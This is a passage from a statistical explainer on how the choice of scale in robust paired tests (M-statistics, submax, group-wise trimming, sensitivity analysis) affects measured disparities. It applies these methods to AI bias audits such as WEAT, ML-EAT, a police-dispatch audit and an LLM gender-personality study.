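Suppose nine of group B's ten differences were 60 and the tenth were 0. Sorted, all 20 differences would be one 0, five 2s, five 3s and nine 60s. The tenth and eleventh values would both be 3, so $h_0$ would rise only from 2 to 3, and it would still be 3 if the nine 60s were 6,000s. If all ten of group B's differences were 60 instead, the tenth value would be 3 and the eleventh 60, so $h_0$ would jump to 31.5.

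But when nine of the ten values in group B are 60, 60 is the group's typical result and no longer an outlier, and the mean difference is 54. The shared scale still caps each 60 at 9, so the trimmed mean is 8.1. The median does not depend on which group each value came from, so the method caps a large disparity in one group exactly as it caps scattered errors.

### A real disparity clipped by the shared scale

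The same thing can happen without an extreme prompt. Suppose group C has the ten differences 1, −1, 1, −1, 2, −2, 1, −1, 1 and −1, and group D has the five differences 10, 12, −4, 14 and 20. Group C shows small variations in both directions but no disparity. Group D has a large disparity, with a mean of 10.4.

Eight of the fifteen absolute differences are 1, so $h_0$ is 1 and the cap is 3 points. Group C is unaffected. All of group D's values exceed the cap in absolute value, so they become 3, 3, −3, 3 and 3, and the group's mean drops from 10.4 to 1.8.

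The −4 now counts as much as the 20. Only the signs still matter, so the M-statistic has become a sign test, which counts the positive differences. On group D's raw differences, two of the 32 sign patterns give a sum at least as large as the observed one, so p is 0.06. After trimming, six do, so p is 0.19, the same as in a sign test with four positives out of five.

This result comes from the mixture of groups, not from an outlier. The scale $h_0$ would still be 1 if we replaced group D's values with any five numbers, because group C supplies more than half the data. The next table keeps group C at ten prompts and enlarges group D by repeating its five values.

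| Prompts in group D | $h_0$ | Cap | Trimmed mean of group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 6.4 |
| 15 | 4 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 10.4 |

The model treats group D the same way in every row. The group's trimmed mean rises almost sixfold only because the evaluator wrote more prompts for it.

More generally, if a group supplies a share $w$ of the prompts and all its absolute differences are larger than everyone else's, then $h_0$ is roughly the $0.5/(1-w)$ quantile of the other groups' absolute differences. With ten groups of equal size, $w$ is 0.1, so a disparity in one group, however large, can move the scale only from the other groups' median to about their 56th percentile. An audit that covers many groups is therefore especially prone to this failure when the model treats only one of them badly.

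Fan and Small reach the same conclusion for large samples. A median taken over the mixture underestimates the scale of the subgroup with the large effect, and the resulting excess trimming makes the test behave much like a sign test. They add that small differences are usually less likely than large ones to be positive when there is a real effect, so weighting both equally reduces power. In group D, the one difference with the wrong sign is also the smallest. The same arithmetic applies whenever one group's differences are much larger than most of the others, whatever the scores measure.

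A shared median can also be too large for a group. In the last row of the table, the cap is 30 points. If one of group C's differences were 25 instead of 1, it would not be trimmed, even though it is 25 times the group's typical difference, and group C's mean would rise from 0 to 2.4. So the shared median protects group C from outliers only when group D is small.

The choice of scale matters much less when groups have similar spreads. Rosenbaum's older manual illustrates this with data on DNA damage in tannery workers. His original paper used one median for two comparisons, of controls with workers and of workers with low and high exposure to chromium. The software computes a new median for the second comparison, which changes the p-value only slightly. Rosenbaum writes in the manual that there is "no obvious reason to prefer one approach over the other". That seems fair for the tannery data,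 but groups C and D give a reason to prefer one approach.

### When the scale is zero

If more than half of all the differences are zero, $h_0$ is zero and step 3 would divide by zero. This can easily happen with refusals or coarse ratings, where both versions of a prompt often get the same score.

Rosenbaum's remedy is to raise lambda, which replaces the median with a higher quantile of the absolute differences. Suppose there are twenty differences: twelve 0s, three 1s, three −1s and two 10s. Their median absolute difference is 0. With lambda at 0.75, the scale is 1, the cap is 3, and the mean of the capped differences is 0.3. With lambda at 0.95, the scale is 10, no difference reaches the cap, and the mean is 1.0. The evaluator's choice of lambda determines whether the two 10s count in full.

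A higher lambda also reduces resistance to outliers. The median can tolerate extreme values in almost half the data, the 0.75 quantile in about a quarter, and the 0.95 quantile in about one twentieth.

When the scale is zero, the scoring function in submax prints a warning to increase lambda, then continues with the raw differences, without scaling or trimming them. An evaluator who misses the warning would wrongly believe that the test had limited the outliers.

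For yes/no outcomes, a high enough lambda solves the problem. Every nonzero difference is 1 or −1, so any lambda that gives a nonzero scale will normally give a scale of 1, and the cap never applies. The sign-flipping test then becomes McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no data that uses only the pairs where the two answers differ.

A scale just above zero is more dangerous because it triggers no warning. If a judge gives scores with decimals and most differences are around 0.01, the cap is about 0.03. In every group, a difference of 0.05 then counts as much as a difference of 50.

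## Scoring each subgroup on its own scale

Group D's disparity disappeared because the median came from another group. Fan and Small propose a separate median for each subgroup. Their test trims each difference at three times its subgroup's median, then converts the scores back to the original units. They designed it for observational studies, where treatment isn't randomly assigned, and judge it by how much hidden bias a result can withstand.

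### Why larger effects are harder to explain away

In an observational study, an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated people could produce the result even if the treatment did nothing. The larger the apparent effect, the larger that difference would have to be to explain it. Hsu, Small and Rosenbaum (2013) point out in *Effect Modification and Design Sensitivity in Observational Studies* that results may be less sensitive to this bias in subgroups where the effect is larger.

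For example, Lee, Small and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Effect Modification in an Observational Study of Surgical Mortality*, analysed 23,715 pairs of American patients who had the same operation, one at a hospital recognised for superior nursing and the other at a conventional hospital. An earlier analysis of mostly the same patients had found mortality of 4.8% at the hospitals with superior nursing and 5.8% at the conventional ones. The benefit was hardest to attribute to other causes among patients who had fairly serious operations but no other life-threatening condition, such as heart failure. The type of hospital may make little difference to patients who are healthy enough to do well anywhere or so ill that they do badly regardless.

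A firm result in one subgroup can also make weaker results in other subgroups more believable. Lee, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *A Powerful Approach to the Study of Moderate Effect Modification*, compare this to smoking. Once we know that heavy smoking causes a great deal of lung cancer, we can more easily accept that second-hand smoke causes some.

However, the hidden bias may be larger in the subgroup with the larger apparent effect. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Duan, Engelman and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger association between sleep problems and faster cognitive decline in men than in women. If psychological stress varies more among men than among women, it could distort the men's result more, and adjusting for stress might remove the difference between the sexes.

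### The sensitivity parameter Γ

The sensitivity parameter Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which hidden differences may change the odds of treatment between two people who match on everything recorded. In a pair where exactly one person receives the treatment, let $\pi$ be the probability that it is the first person. Then

$$\frac{1}{1+\Gamma} \le \pi \le \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}.$$

When Γ is 1, $\pi$ is 1/2 and the treatment is as good as randomly assigned. When Γ is 2, $\pi$ can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, and when Γ is 4, anywhere from 1/5 to 4/5. Analysts can't determine from the data how much hidden bias a study has, so they repeat the test with increasing values of Γ and report the value at which they can no longer reject the hypothesis of no effect.

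The calculation extends the sign-flipping test, in which each sign is positive with probability 1/2 if the treatment has no effect. In the worst case for a given Γ, hidden bias raises this probability to $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$.

Suppose group A's ten differences, all positive, came from an observational study. The worst-case p-value would be $(\Gamma/(1+\Gamma))^{10}$, which is 0.001 at Γ = 1, 0.017 at Γ = 2 and 0.056 at Γ = 3. The result would be significant at the 5% level up to a Γ of about 2.9.

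With many pairs, analysts use a normal approximation. If $q_i$ is the size of the $i$th trimmed score and $T$ is the sum of the scores with their signs, the worst-case result in standard deviations is

$$z_\Gamma = \frac{T - \frac{\Gamma-1}{\Gamma+1}\sum q_i}{\frac{2\sqrt{\Gamma}}{1+\Gamma}\sqrt{\sum q_i^2}}.$$

A single one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when $z_\Gamma$ is at least 1.65. A negative $z_\Gamma$ means that hidden bias of size Γ could by itself produce a larger sum than the one observed; it does not mean that the treatment did harm.

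Γ is easier to judge when split into two parts, because a hidden trait can create a false effect only if it is related to both the treatment and the outcome. Duan and colleagues use the formula $\Gamma = (\Lambda\Delta+1)/(\Lambda+\Delta)$, where the trait multiplies the odds of treatment by $\Lambda$ and the odds of a higher outcome by $\Delta$. A trait that doubles both odds corresponds to a Γ of only 1.25. For a Γ of 4, a trait would have to multiply both odds by nearly 8.

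### Design sensitivity

Rosenbaum introduced design sensitivity in 2004 to compare study designs in large samples. Suppose that the treatment works and there is no hidden bias, although the investigator can't know this. The power of a sensitivity analysis is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis of no effect at a given Γ. Lee and colleagues define the design sensitivity, $\tilde\Gamma$, by what happens to this power as the sample grows. The power tends to 1 if Γ is below $\tilde\Gamma$ and to 0 if Γ is above it. (Fan and Small reverse the two directions in one sentence of their paper, but their results follow this definition.)

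For matched pairs, a little algebra gives the design sensitivity a simple form. Let $P$ be the total of the positive scores and $N$ the total size of the negative ones. The observed sum is $P-N$, and the worst-case expected sum is $(P+N)(\Gamma-1)/(\Gamma+1)$. These are equal when

$$\Gamma = \frac{P}{N}.$$

As the sample grows, $P/N$ approaches the design sensitivity, and excessive trimming can lower it. Group D's differences are 10, 12, −4, 14 and 20, so on the raw values $P/N$ is 56/4, or 14. After trimming by the shared scale, they are 3, 3, −3, 3 and 3, and $P/N$ is 12/3, or 4. Five pairs are far too few to estimate a design sensitivity, but the ratio also falls in large samples whenever the negative differences tend to be smaller than the positive ones, because trimming everything to one size then shrinks $P$ proportionally more than $N$.

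### The submax method

The subgroup with the largest effect is rarely known in advance. Testing many subgroups and reporting the best result would produce false positives, so the analysis must correct for multiple testing. The submax ("subgroup maximum") method of Lee and colleagues makes this correction using the overlap between subgroups.

Suppose a researcher has $L$ yes/no characteristics, such as sex, smoking and poverty. Combining them would give $2^L$ small groups, such as poor women who smoke. The submax method instead splits the whole sample by one characteristic at a time, which gives $2L$ subgroup tests, and adds one test of all pairs. Five characteristics therefore give 11 tests. If each characteristic splits the sample evenly, every subgroup test uses half of the pairs, whereas the 32 combined groups would each contain about 3% of them on average.

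The method compares the largest of the $2L+1$ results with a critical value that accounts for their correlation. The results for men and women are independent because they come from different people, but the results for men and smokers are correlated because many men smoke. In a balanced design, tests based on different characteristics have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with the test of all pairs. With seven tests, the Bonferroni correction, which ignores correlation, would require a result of 2.45 standard deviations, while submax requires 2.31 in the example below.

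Lee and colleagues applied the method to an American health survey that began in the 1970s. They matched 470 adults who were very inactive with 470 who were very active, and compared how long the two groups lived. The table gives three of the seven results at three values of Γ.

| Γ | All 470 pairs | 195 pairs of men | 275 pairs of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.29 | 5.19 | 3.82 |
| 1.40 | 3.70 | 3.47 | 1.89 |
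| 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.33 | 0.58 |

At Γ = 1, the test of all pairs gives the strongest result. At Γ = 1.77, only the result for men exceeds 2.31, and at Γ = 1.78 no result does. Hidden bias weakens the result for all pairs faster than the result for men because the women's result is more sensitive to it.

Searching the subgroups still raises the critical value, and in this example that outweighs the benefit. A single test of all pairs, planned in advance, would have needed only 1.65, and it still gives 1.93 at Γ = 1.78. Submax does better when the effect differs more between subgroups. Lee and colleagues calculated its power for a rank-based test with 2,016 pairs and five characteristics. When the effect was 0.6 standard deviations in one half of the sample and 0.4 in the other, submax had a power of 0.96 at Γ = 2.8, compared with 0.52 for a single test of all pairs. When the effect was 0.5 everywhere,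 submax had less power than the single test, 0.46 compared with 0.60.

In very large samples, the loss of power from correcting for multiple tests disappears, because the design sensitivity of submax equals the highest design sensitivity among its component tests. In the example with effects of 0.6 and 0.4, submax has a design sensitivity of 4.05, compared with 3.13 for the test of all pairs. At any Γ between these two values, submax would almost certainly detect the effect in a large enough study, while the test of all pairs would almost certainly miss it.

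Real studies are smaller, and testing too many characteristics can eliminate the advantage. Duan and colleagues simulated 200 to 600 pairs with 4 to 20 characteristics, only two of which changed the effect. When effects were small, submax with every characteristic had little more power than submax without the two that mattered. Submax did better when a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the data into groups, first selected the promising characteristics.

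The tree uses only the absolute differences to choose characteristics. If the treatment has no effect, swapping who received it changes the sign of a difference but not its size, so the sizes give no information about the signs that the test will use. Hsu, Zubizarreta and colleagues prove in *Strong control of the family-wise error rate in observational studies* that this procedure keeps false positives under control, even though it chooses the characteristics from the data. They note that the M-test relies on the same principle when it takes its scale from a quantile of the absolute differences. Scaling each subgroup by its own median absolute difference is valid for the same reason.

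### Trimming within the group, then restoring the units

The original submax method can use several kinds of score. M-statistics with one median for the whole study trim the subgroup with the large effect too heavily, as described above. This defeats the purpose of the method, which is to find that subgroup.

Fan and Small's group M-statistic replaces the shared median $h_0$ with the subgroup's own median absolute difference, $h_{g0}$, and adds a multiplication at the end:

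$$T_g^{\text{sub}} = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(D_{gi})\,\psi\!\left(\frac{|D_{gi}|}{h_{g0}}\right) h_{g0}.$$

The default $\psi$ caps scaled values at 3, so this is the same as capping each difference at $3h_{g0}$ and adding the results in the original units. A 10-point difference still counts as 10 points if it is under the cap.

For group D, the absolute differences in order are 4, 10, 12, 14 and 20. The median is 12 and the cap is 36, so no difference is capped and the mean stays at 10.4. Group C has a median of 1 and a cap of 3, and its mean stays at zero.

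If group D's 20 were 200, the raw mean would rise to 46.4. Under group scales, the median would still be 12 and the cap 36, so the 200 would count as 36 and the trimmed mean would be $(10+12-4+14+36)/5 = 13.6$.

| | Raw mean | Shared scale | Group scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group D | 10.4 | 1.8 | 10.4 |
| Group D with 200 in place of 20 | 46.4 | 1.8 | 13.6 |

Group D scores 1.8 on the shared scale whether its largest value is 20 or 200. The group scale keeps the disparity and limits the outlier's effect.

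Group scales also stop the number of prompts in one group from affecting another group's mean. Group D's trimmed mean is now 10.4 whether it has five prompts or twenty. If group D had twenty prompts, a single 25 in group C would raise group C's mean to 0.2, compared with 2.4 under the shared scale.

The median absolute difference grows when the whole group shifts, and the cap grows with it, so a group's typical difference can never exceed its own cap.

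Group-wise trimming differs from group-wise standardising, which would leave the scores divided by each group's scale. Suppose group E's differences are a tenth of group D's: 1, 1.2, −0.4, 1.4 and 2. Group E's median absolute difference is 1.2. Dividing each group's differences by its median absolute difference gives both groups a mean of 0.87, which makes their disparities look equal. The group M-statistic gives 10.4 for group D and 1.04 for group E.

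The final multiplication doesn't change the p-value when a test covers only one group, because it multiplies the observed sum and every sum under flipped signs by the same number. It matters when a test adds groups together, as submax does when it combines young men and older men into a test of all men. The submax package's option for separate scales leaves out the multiplication and so standardises the groups.

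### The malaria study

Fan and Small tested the method on their West African malaria data, from a project that the World Health Organization ran with the Nigerian government. The organisers chose treatment locations for practical reasons such as geography and logistics, and the pairs match only on age and sex, so hidden bias is a serious concern. Each person had at least two blood surveys before treatment and two after.

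Of the 1,560 pairs, 447 were pairs of children aged ten or under and 1,113 were pairs of older people. Dividing the pairs by age and by sex gives five tests: all pairs, the younger group, the older group, women and girls, and men and boys. For the group M-statistic, Fan and Small computed a separate median for each of the four combinations of age and sex.

The younger group had the largest of the five results for every statistic and every Γ reported. The next table shows those results. The critical value is 2.20 for the raw differences and the shared scale, and 2.18 for the group scales.

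| Γ | Raw differences | Shared scale | Group scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.63 | 4.86 | 6.73 |
| 2.7 | 4.74 | 2.31 | 4.74 |
| 3.0 | 4.11 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 4.0 | 2.42 | −0.96 | 2.29 |
| 4.1 | 2.28 | −1.17 | 2.14 |

The test rejects the hypothesis of no effect up to Γ = 4.1 with raw differences, 2.7 with the shared scale and 4.0 with group scales. Under the shared scale, a hidden trait that multiplied the odds of both treatment and a better outcome by 5.5 would be enough to explain away the result. Under group scales, the trait would have to multiply both odds by about 8. The data are the same, so this difference comes entirely from the scoring.

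The choice of scale matters even more for the test of all 1,560 pairs. At Γ = 3.0, the test statistic is 1.57 with raw differences, −3.56 with the shared scale and 2.81 with group scales. Only the last exceeds its critical value. Group scales probably give a larger statistic than raw differences because they trim extreme values among the older people, whose typical difference is small, while leaving most of the children's differences intact.

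In the younger group, however, trimming did no better than the raw differences, and it did 0.1 worse in the final comparison. The case for group scales in these data is that they protect against outliers with almost no loss. The data don't show how valuable that protection is, partly because Fan and Small had already used a robust average to combine each person's blood surveys, which probably removed some extreme values before the comparison.

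### Five simulated situations

The simulations show more clearly when each scoring method does well. Fan and Small generated 1,000 pairs in four equal groups, with a larger effect in one half of the sample and no hidden bias, and repeated each situation 10,000 times. In the next table, $z$ is noise from a normal distribution and $t$ is noise from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. The last three columns give the design sensitivity of the submax method with each kind of score.

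| Situation | Larger-effect half | Other half | Raw differences | Shared scale | Group scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5+10z$ | $0.5+t$ | 3.53 | 2.92 | 3.47 |
| 2 | $5+5t$ | $0.5+0.5t$ | 5.59 | 5.30 | 5.96 |
| 3 | $4+5z$ | $0.2+z$ | 7.66 | 5.49 | 7.57 |
| 4 | $5+5t$ | $0.2+0.5z$ | 5.59 | 5.00 | 5.96 |
| 5 | $1+t$ | $0.5+t$ | 5.59 | 5.99 | 5.96 |

Group scales do best in situations 2 and 4, where the half with the larger effect has heavy tails. Raw differences do slightly better in situations 1 and 3, where that half follows a bell curve and has no outliers worth trimming. The shared scale does slightly better in situation 5, where the two halves have the same spread and fairly similar effects. Group scales trail by less than 0.1 in these three situations, while the shared scale trails by more than 2 points in situation 3.

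The problem with a shared scale is especially clear in situations 2, 4 and 5. The half with the larger effect is the same in all three, apart from a change of units from $1+t$ to $5+5t$. Raw differences and group scales give this half the same design sensitivity in all three situations. Under the shared scale, its design sensitivity ranges from 5.00 to 5.99 because it depends on the other half of the sample.

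In situation 4, the shared median is about 0.95, which puts the cap at about 2.9. This is below the typical difference of 5 in the larger-effect half, so the test treats most of that half's positive differences as equal. That half's own median is about 5.8, which gives a cap of about 17. The design sensitivity for that half is 5.00 with the shared scale, about midway between the 4.1 that a sign test would have and the 5.96 with group scales.

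Weighting small and large differences equally is a greater disadvantage when there is hidden bias. To rule out bias of size Γ, a difference has to be positive with a probability of more than $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$, which is 80% when Γ is 4. As Γ increases, small differences usually fall short of this threshold before large ones do.

The next table shows the power with 1,000 pairs. For each situation it uses a value of Γ at which the methods clearly differ.

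| Situation | Γ | Raw differences | Shared scale | Group scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

In situation 3, the shared scale detects the effect in 5% of runs and the group scales detect it in 66%. In situation 2, the shared scale has more power than the raw differences even though its design sensitivity is lower. Heavy tails still make the raw mean erratic with 1,000 pairs, and this can matter more than design sensitivity, which applies only in very large samples.

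At Γ = 1, all three methods had a power of 1.000 in every situation, so the simulations don't show whether group scales help when there is no hidden bias to rule out. An evaluator who writes both versions of each prompt is closer to that case. Smaller samples or smaller effects might reveal a difference between the methods, but Fan and Small did not try them.

### Claims about a particular subgroup

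When the largest submax result exceeds the critical value, the method rejects only the hypothesis that the treatment had no effect on anyone. In the malaria study, the largest result came from the children, but rejecting that hypothesis does not by itself show that the treatment affected children.

Lee and colleagues use closed testing to move from the global hypothesis to particular subgroups. To claim an effect in women, the analyst must reject every hypothesis of no effect that covers women, whether alone or together with other subgroups. Tests of fewer subgroups involve fewer comparisons than the global test, so their critical values are no higher and often lower. In the study of inactivity at Γ = 1.4, the women's result was 1.89, below the global critical value of 2.31. But the hypothesis of no effect in either women or people who were not poor had a critical value of 1.92, and the larger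 of the two groups' results, 2.12, exceeded it. The women's result also exceeded the critical value for women alone, which was 1.65. Closed testing found an effect in women as well as in the other five subgroups.

In closed testing, the analyst can compute the scores for a test of no effect in one subgroup using only the outcomes of pairs in that subgroup. Suppose the analyst is testing the hypothesis of no effect in group C, and the treatment has a large effect in group D. The sizes of group D's differences then depend on who received the treatment. If the analyst uses those differences to set group C's scale, group C's scores are no longer fixed when the signs flip, and the p-value is no longer justified.

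Group scales satisfy this rule automatically, but one median for the whole study breaks it. *Package {submax}*, the software's manual, likewise says that the scores in the inactivity study don't need to be computed separately in each subgroup for the global test, but that doing so is part of closed testing. An analyst can also satisfy the rule by computing a new shared median for each hypothesis from only the pairs it covers, as submax does by default, but the median for a test of groups C and D together would still clip group D.

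### How much each group counts in the overall test

Restoring the original units gives groups with large differences more influence over any test that adds groups together. Suppose group C's differences were all positive: eight 1s and two 2s. They add up to 12, which is 3 standard deviations above zero under random signs. Suppose also group D's differences were 10, −12, −4, −14 and 20, which add up to zero.

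The combined sum is still 12, but its standard deviation under random signs rises from 4 to 29.5 because group D's five pairs contribute 98% of the variance. Group C's consistent disparity then amounts to only 0.4 standard deviations. Standardising each group by its own median would give a combined result of 2.6 standard deviations.

In this example, standardising has more power because the smaller disparity is more consistent. But it treats a typical difference of 1 point in group C as equal to a typical difference of 12 points in group D, which makes little sense if the points measure harm. The submax method reduces the problem by testing subgroups separately as well as together, so group C's disparity can still be detected in its own test, though this requires a higher critical value.

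That safeguard works only for subgroups that have their own test. Submax doesn't test combinations of characteristics, such as young men, although Fan and Small compute a separate scale for each combination. A small but steady effect among young men could go undetected in the test of all men if the older men's differences were large and erratic.

The number of combinations also limits how many characteristics an analyst can use. Fan and Small used at most two, which gave them four groups with at least 250 pairs each in the simulations. Five characteristics would require 32 medians, and the 2,016 pairs in Lee and colleagues' power calculation would leave 63 pairs for each.

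## What AI bias audits and benchmarks use as their scale

Audits of AI bias generally use simpler scales than the group-specific scales Fan and Small developed for medical studies. Some divide a difference by the standard deviation of all scores combined, others divide by an average of the groups' standard deviations, and many don't divide at all. Some evaluators also fit statistical models to the prompts, mainly to estimate how uncertain a result is.

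### The combined standard deviation in WEAT

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published in 2017, is an early bias test that many later ones copied. It examines word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Words with similar uses have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

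WEAT compares two sets of target words, such as words for maths ($X$) and for the arts ($Y$), with two sets of attribute words, such as male ($A$) and female ($B$). The association of a word $w$ is its average similarity to $A$ minus its average similarity to $B$:

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The effect size is then

$$d_{\text{WEAT}} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{SD}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w)}.$$

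The denominator is the standard deviation of all the target words together. Unlike the pooled standard deviation, it measures every word from the overall mean, so the distance between the two groups increases the denominator as well as the numerator. For two groups of equal size, with means that differ by $\Delta$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula becomes

$$d_{\text{WEAT}} = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \Delta^2/4}}.$$

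This can't exceed 2, however large $\Delta$ is. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove this limit for WEAT in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*. The next table applies the formula to harm scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group.

| Difference between groups | Divided by pooled SD | Divided by combined SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
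| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.00 |

The two scales agree for small differences. In the last two rows, a tenfold increase in the disparity raises the score from 1.96 to 2.00.

The ceiling also depends on group sizes. If one group supplies a share $w$ of the values, the ceiling is $1/\sqrt{w(1-w)}$, which is 3.33 when $w$ is 10%. Adding prompts to one group therefore changes the highest score either group can get.

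With more than two groups, one group's disparity shrinks the others' scores. Suppose ten equal groups each have a standard deviation of 1, nine have a mean paired difference of 0.5, and the tenth has a mean of 10. The combined standard deviation is 3.02, so each of the nine scores 0.17. With the pooled standard deviation of 1, each would score 0.5. The tenth group's real disparity inflates the combined standard deviation, even without an extreme prompt or cap.

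Schröder and colleagues applied WEAT to DistilBERT, a small language model, using job titles stereotyped as male or female. The associations of the male and female titles were clearly separate in a short list and overlapped slightly in a longer one, yet the short list had the lower WEAT effect size. The effect size rises when the words within each group cluster more tightly, so it partly measures how uniform the chosen words are.

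They identify two more problems with the effect size. If every target word has the same association, the two groups do not differ at all, but the effect size is undefined because its denominator is zero. If each group contains the same mixture of biased and neutral words, the means are equal and the score is zero, even though some of the words are biased.

Removing the denominator doesn't make results comparable between models either, because the largest possible value of $s(w)$ depends on the model. That maximum is the length of the difference between the average male and average female vectors, after each word's vector is scaled to length 1. Schröder and colleagues report lengths from 0.198 to 5.206 for ten models. The definition allows at most 2, so they must have calculated at least the highest figure in some other way.

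### What ML-EAT added

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst argued in 2019 that dividing by the joint standard deviation, as WEAT does, can hide differences in the underlying similarities. In *ML-EAT*, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) respond with three levels of measurement, the first of which is the WEAT score. At the second level, they test separately whether each target group is closer to $A$ or to $B$. They still divide by a combined standard deviation, now over both sets of attribute words, so the ceiling of 2 remains. At the third level, they report the four average similarities without dividing them, each with its own standard deviation.

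The first level can hide much of what the third shows. The table has three of their results for GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on web text. The last column is a rough calculation of WEAT's numerator from the rounded averages.

| Test | WEAT score | $X$ with $A$ / $B$ | $Y$ with $A$ / $B$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.81 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.23 | 0.16 |
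| Young/old names, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.21 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Maths/arts, male/female | 1.05 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.02 |

The difference in the first row is about eight times the one in the last, but the WEAT score is less than twice as high. This is partly because WEAT scores have a ceiling. For equal groups, $d_{\text{WEAT}}/\sqrt{1-d_{\text{WEAT}}^2/4}$ converts a WEAT score back to a pooled one and gives about 4.3 for the first row and 1.2 for the last. The rest of the gap arises because the maths and arts words have more uniform associations.

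Young and old names are both closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, the young names more so. The score comparing them is easy to misread as showing that old names are associated with unpleasant words.

Dividing by the combined standard deviation can magnify tiny changes when the similarities barely vary. Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for associations between pictures of White and Black people and pleasant or unpleasant words. The score was 1.05 without a text prompt and −1.20 with one, but none of the four average similarities, rounded to two decimals, changed by more than 0.01. Pictures of both groups were closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones, with and without the prompt.

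### Pooled standard deviations in the police-dispatch audit

Guey and colleagues calculated Cohen's d for each of their 330 combinations of model, scenario and language, using the pooled standard deviation of the scores for the two versions of the call as the divisor. Each combination therefore has its own scale. ERNIE's d of 5.20 for a shift of 0.933 levels implies a divisor of 0.18. DeepSeek had a larger shift but a lower d, which implies a divisor of 0.66.

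These divisors measure how much a model's answer changed between runs of the same scenario. Guey and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely answer each time, and they attribute the remaining variation to the stock phrases at the start and end of the call. The phrases can't explain all of the variation, because ERNIE sometimes answered identical calls differently. Each model got ten pairs of phrases three times each, so if identical calls had always got identical answers, ERNIE's total shift over the 30 runs would have been a multiple of three levels, but it was 28.

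ERNIE's result is consistent with one version of the call getting the same priority in all 30 runs and the other getting a priority one level away in 28 of its 30. The standard deviations would then be 0 and 0.254, the pooled standard deviation 0.179, and d 5.20. If the other two runs had also differed by one level, the shift would have been a full level, but the pooled standard deviation would have been zero and d undefined.

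Something like this may have happened with the largest shift in the audit. In Mandarin, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated a man standing near a monument with a backpack 2.0 levels less urgent when the caller described him as visibly Muslim. In English, the shift was 1.667 levels in the same direction. Guey and colleagues report a d of −3.57 for the English shift but none for the Mandarin one, perhaps because the answers did not vary.

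For their main comparisons, they take the absolute value of each combination's average shift and average those values over each demographic category, without dividing them by anything. This gives 0.193 levels for religious appearance, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. Absolute values prevent opposite effects from cancelling. For example, the sign of Muslim identity raised the urgency of the abandoned bag but lowered that of the man at the monument, and an ordinary average would hide much of both effects. But random variation can't cancel either, so a category with noisier answers would get a higher average even if the model treated everyone alike.

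Guey and colleagues also used the Mann-Whitney test, which needs no scale. It ranks all the values and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, so an extreme value counts only by its rank. They used it to compare calls about violence in progress, where the average absolute shift was 0.015, with calls open to judgment, where it was 0.207. The p-value was $1.5 \times 10^{-14}$, compared with $5.5 \times 10^{-10}$ for a t-test, so the result doesn't depend on a few extreme combinations. But they did not apply the rank test to the individual combinations, so it doesn't support the values of d for particular models.

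### One gender gap with two effect sizes

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, asked six language models to rate the personality of a job candidate. The prompt said that the company had already decided to hire the candidate and gave nothing else about the candidate except their sex. The models rated the candidate on 100 statements from HEXACO, a standard personality questionnaire, in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. The researchers ran each combination of sex, model and language 400 times, collecting 1.92 million ratings.

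The largest differences were in emotionality, which the questionnaire measures with 16 statements, four for each of four facets. One facet is fearfulness, with statements such as "When it comes to physical danger, he/she is very fearful." For their main results, Choi and colleagues divide by the plain average of the two sexes' standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar X_F - \bar X_M}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_F + s_M)},$$

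where $F$ and $M$ stand for female and male candidates. Choi and colleagues chose this formula to match a study of people in 48 countries. As a check, they also report a "pooled" d. For Claude in Korean, both formulas give 2.04 for emotionality as a whole, but they disagree on every facet. The last two columns below divide the gap by each d to recover the divisor.

| Facet | Gap (points out of 5) | Main d | "Pooled" d | Main divisor | "Pooled" divisor |
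|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearfulness | 0.496 | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Anxiety | 0.452 | 1.34 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Dependence | 0.330 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Sentimentality | 0.365 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

For fearfulness, the two divisors differ by a factor of 1.79, which pooling alone can't explain. With equal numbers of runs, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average variance. It equals the average of the two standard deviations when they are the same, and exceeds it by a factor of at most 1.41, when one of them is zero.

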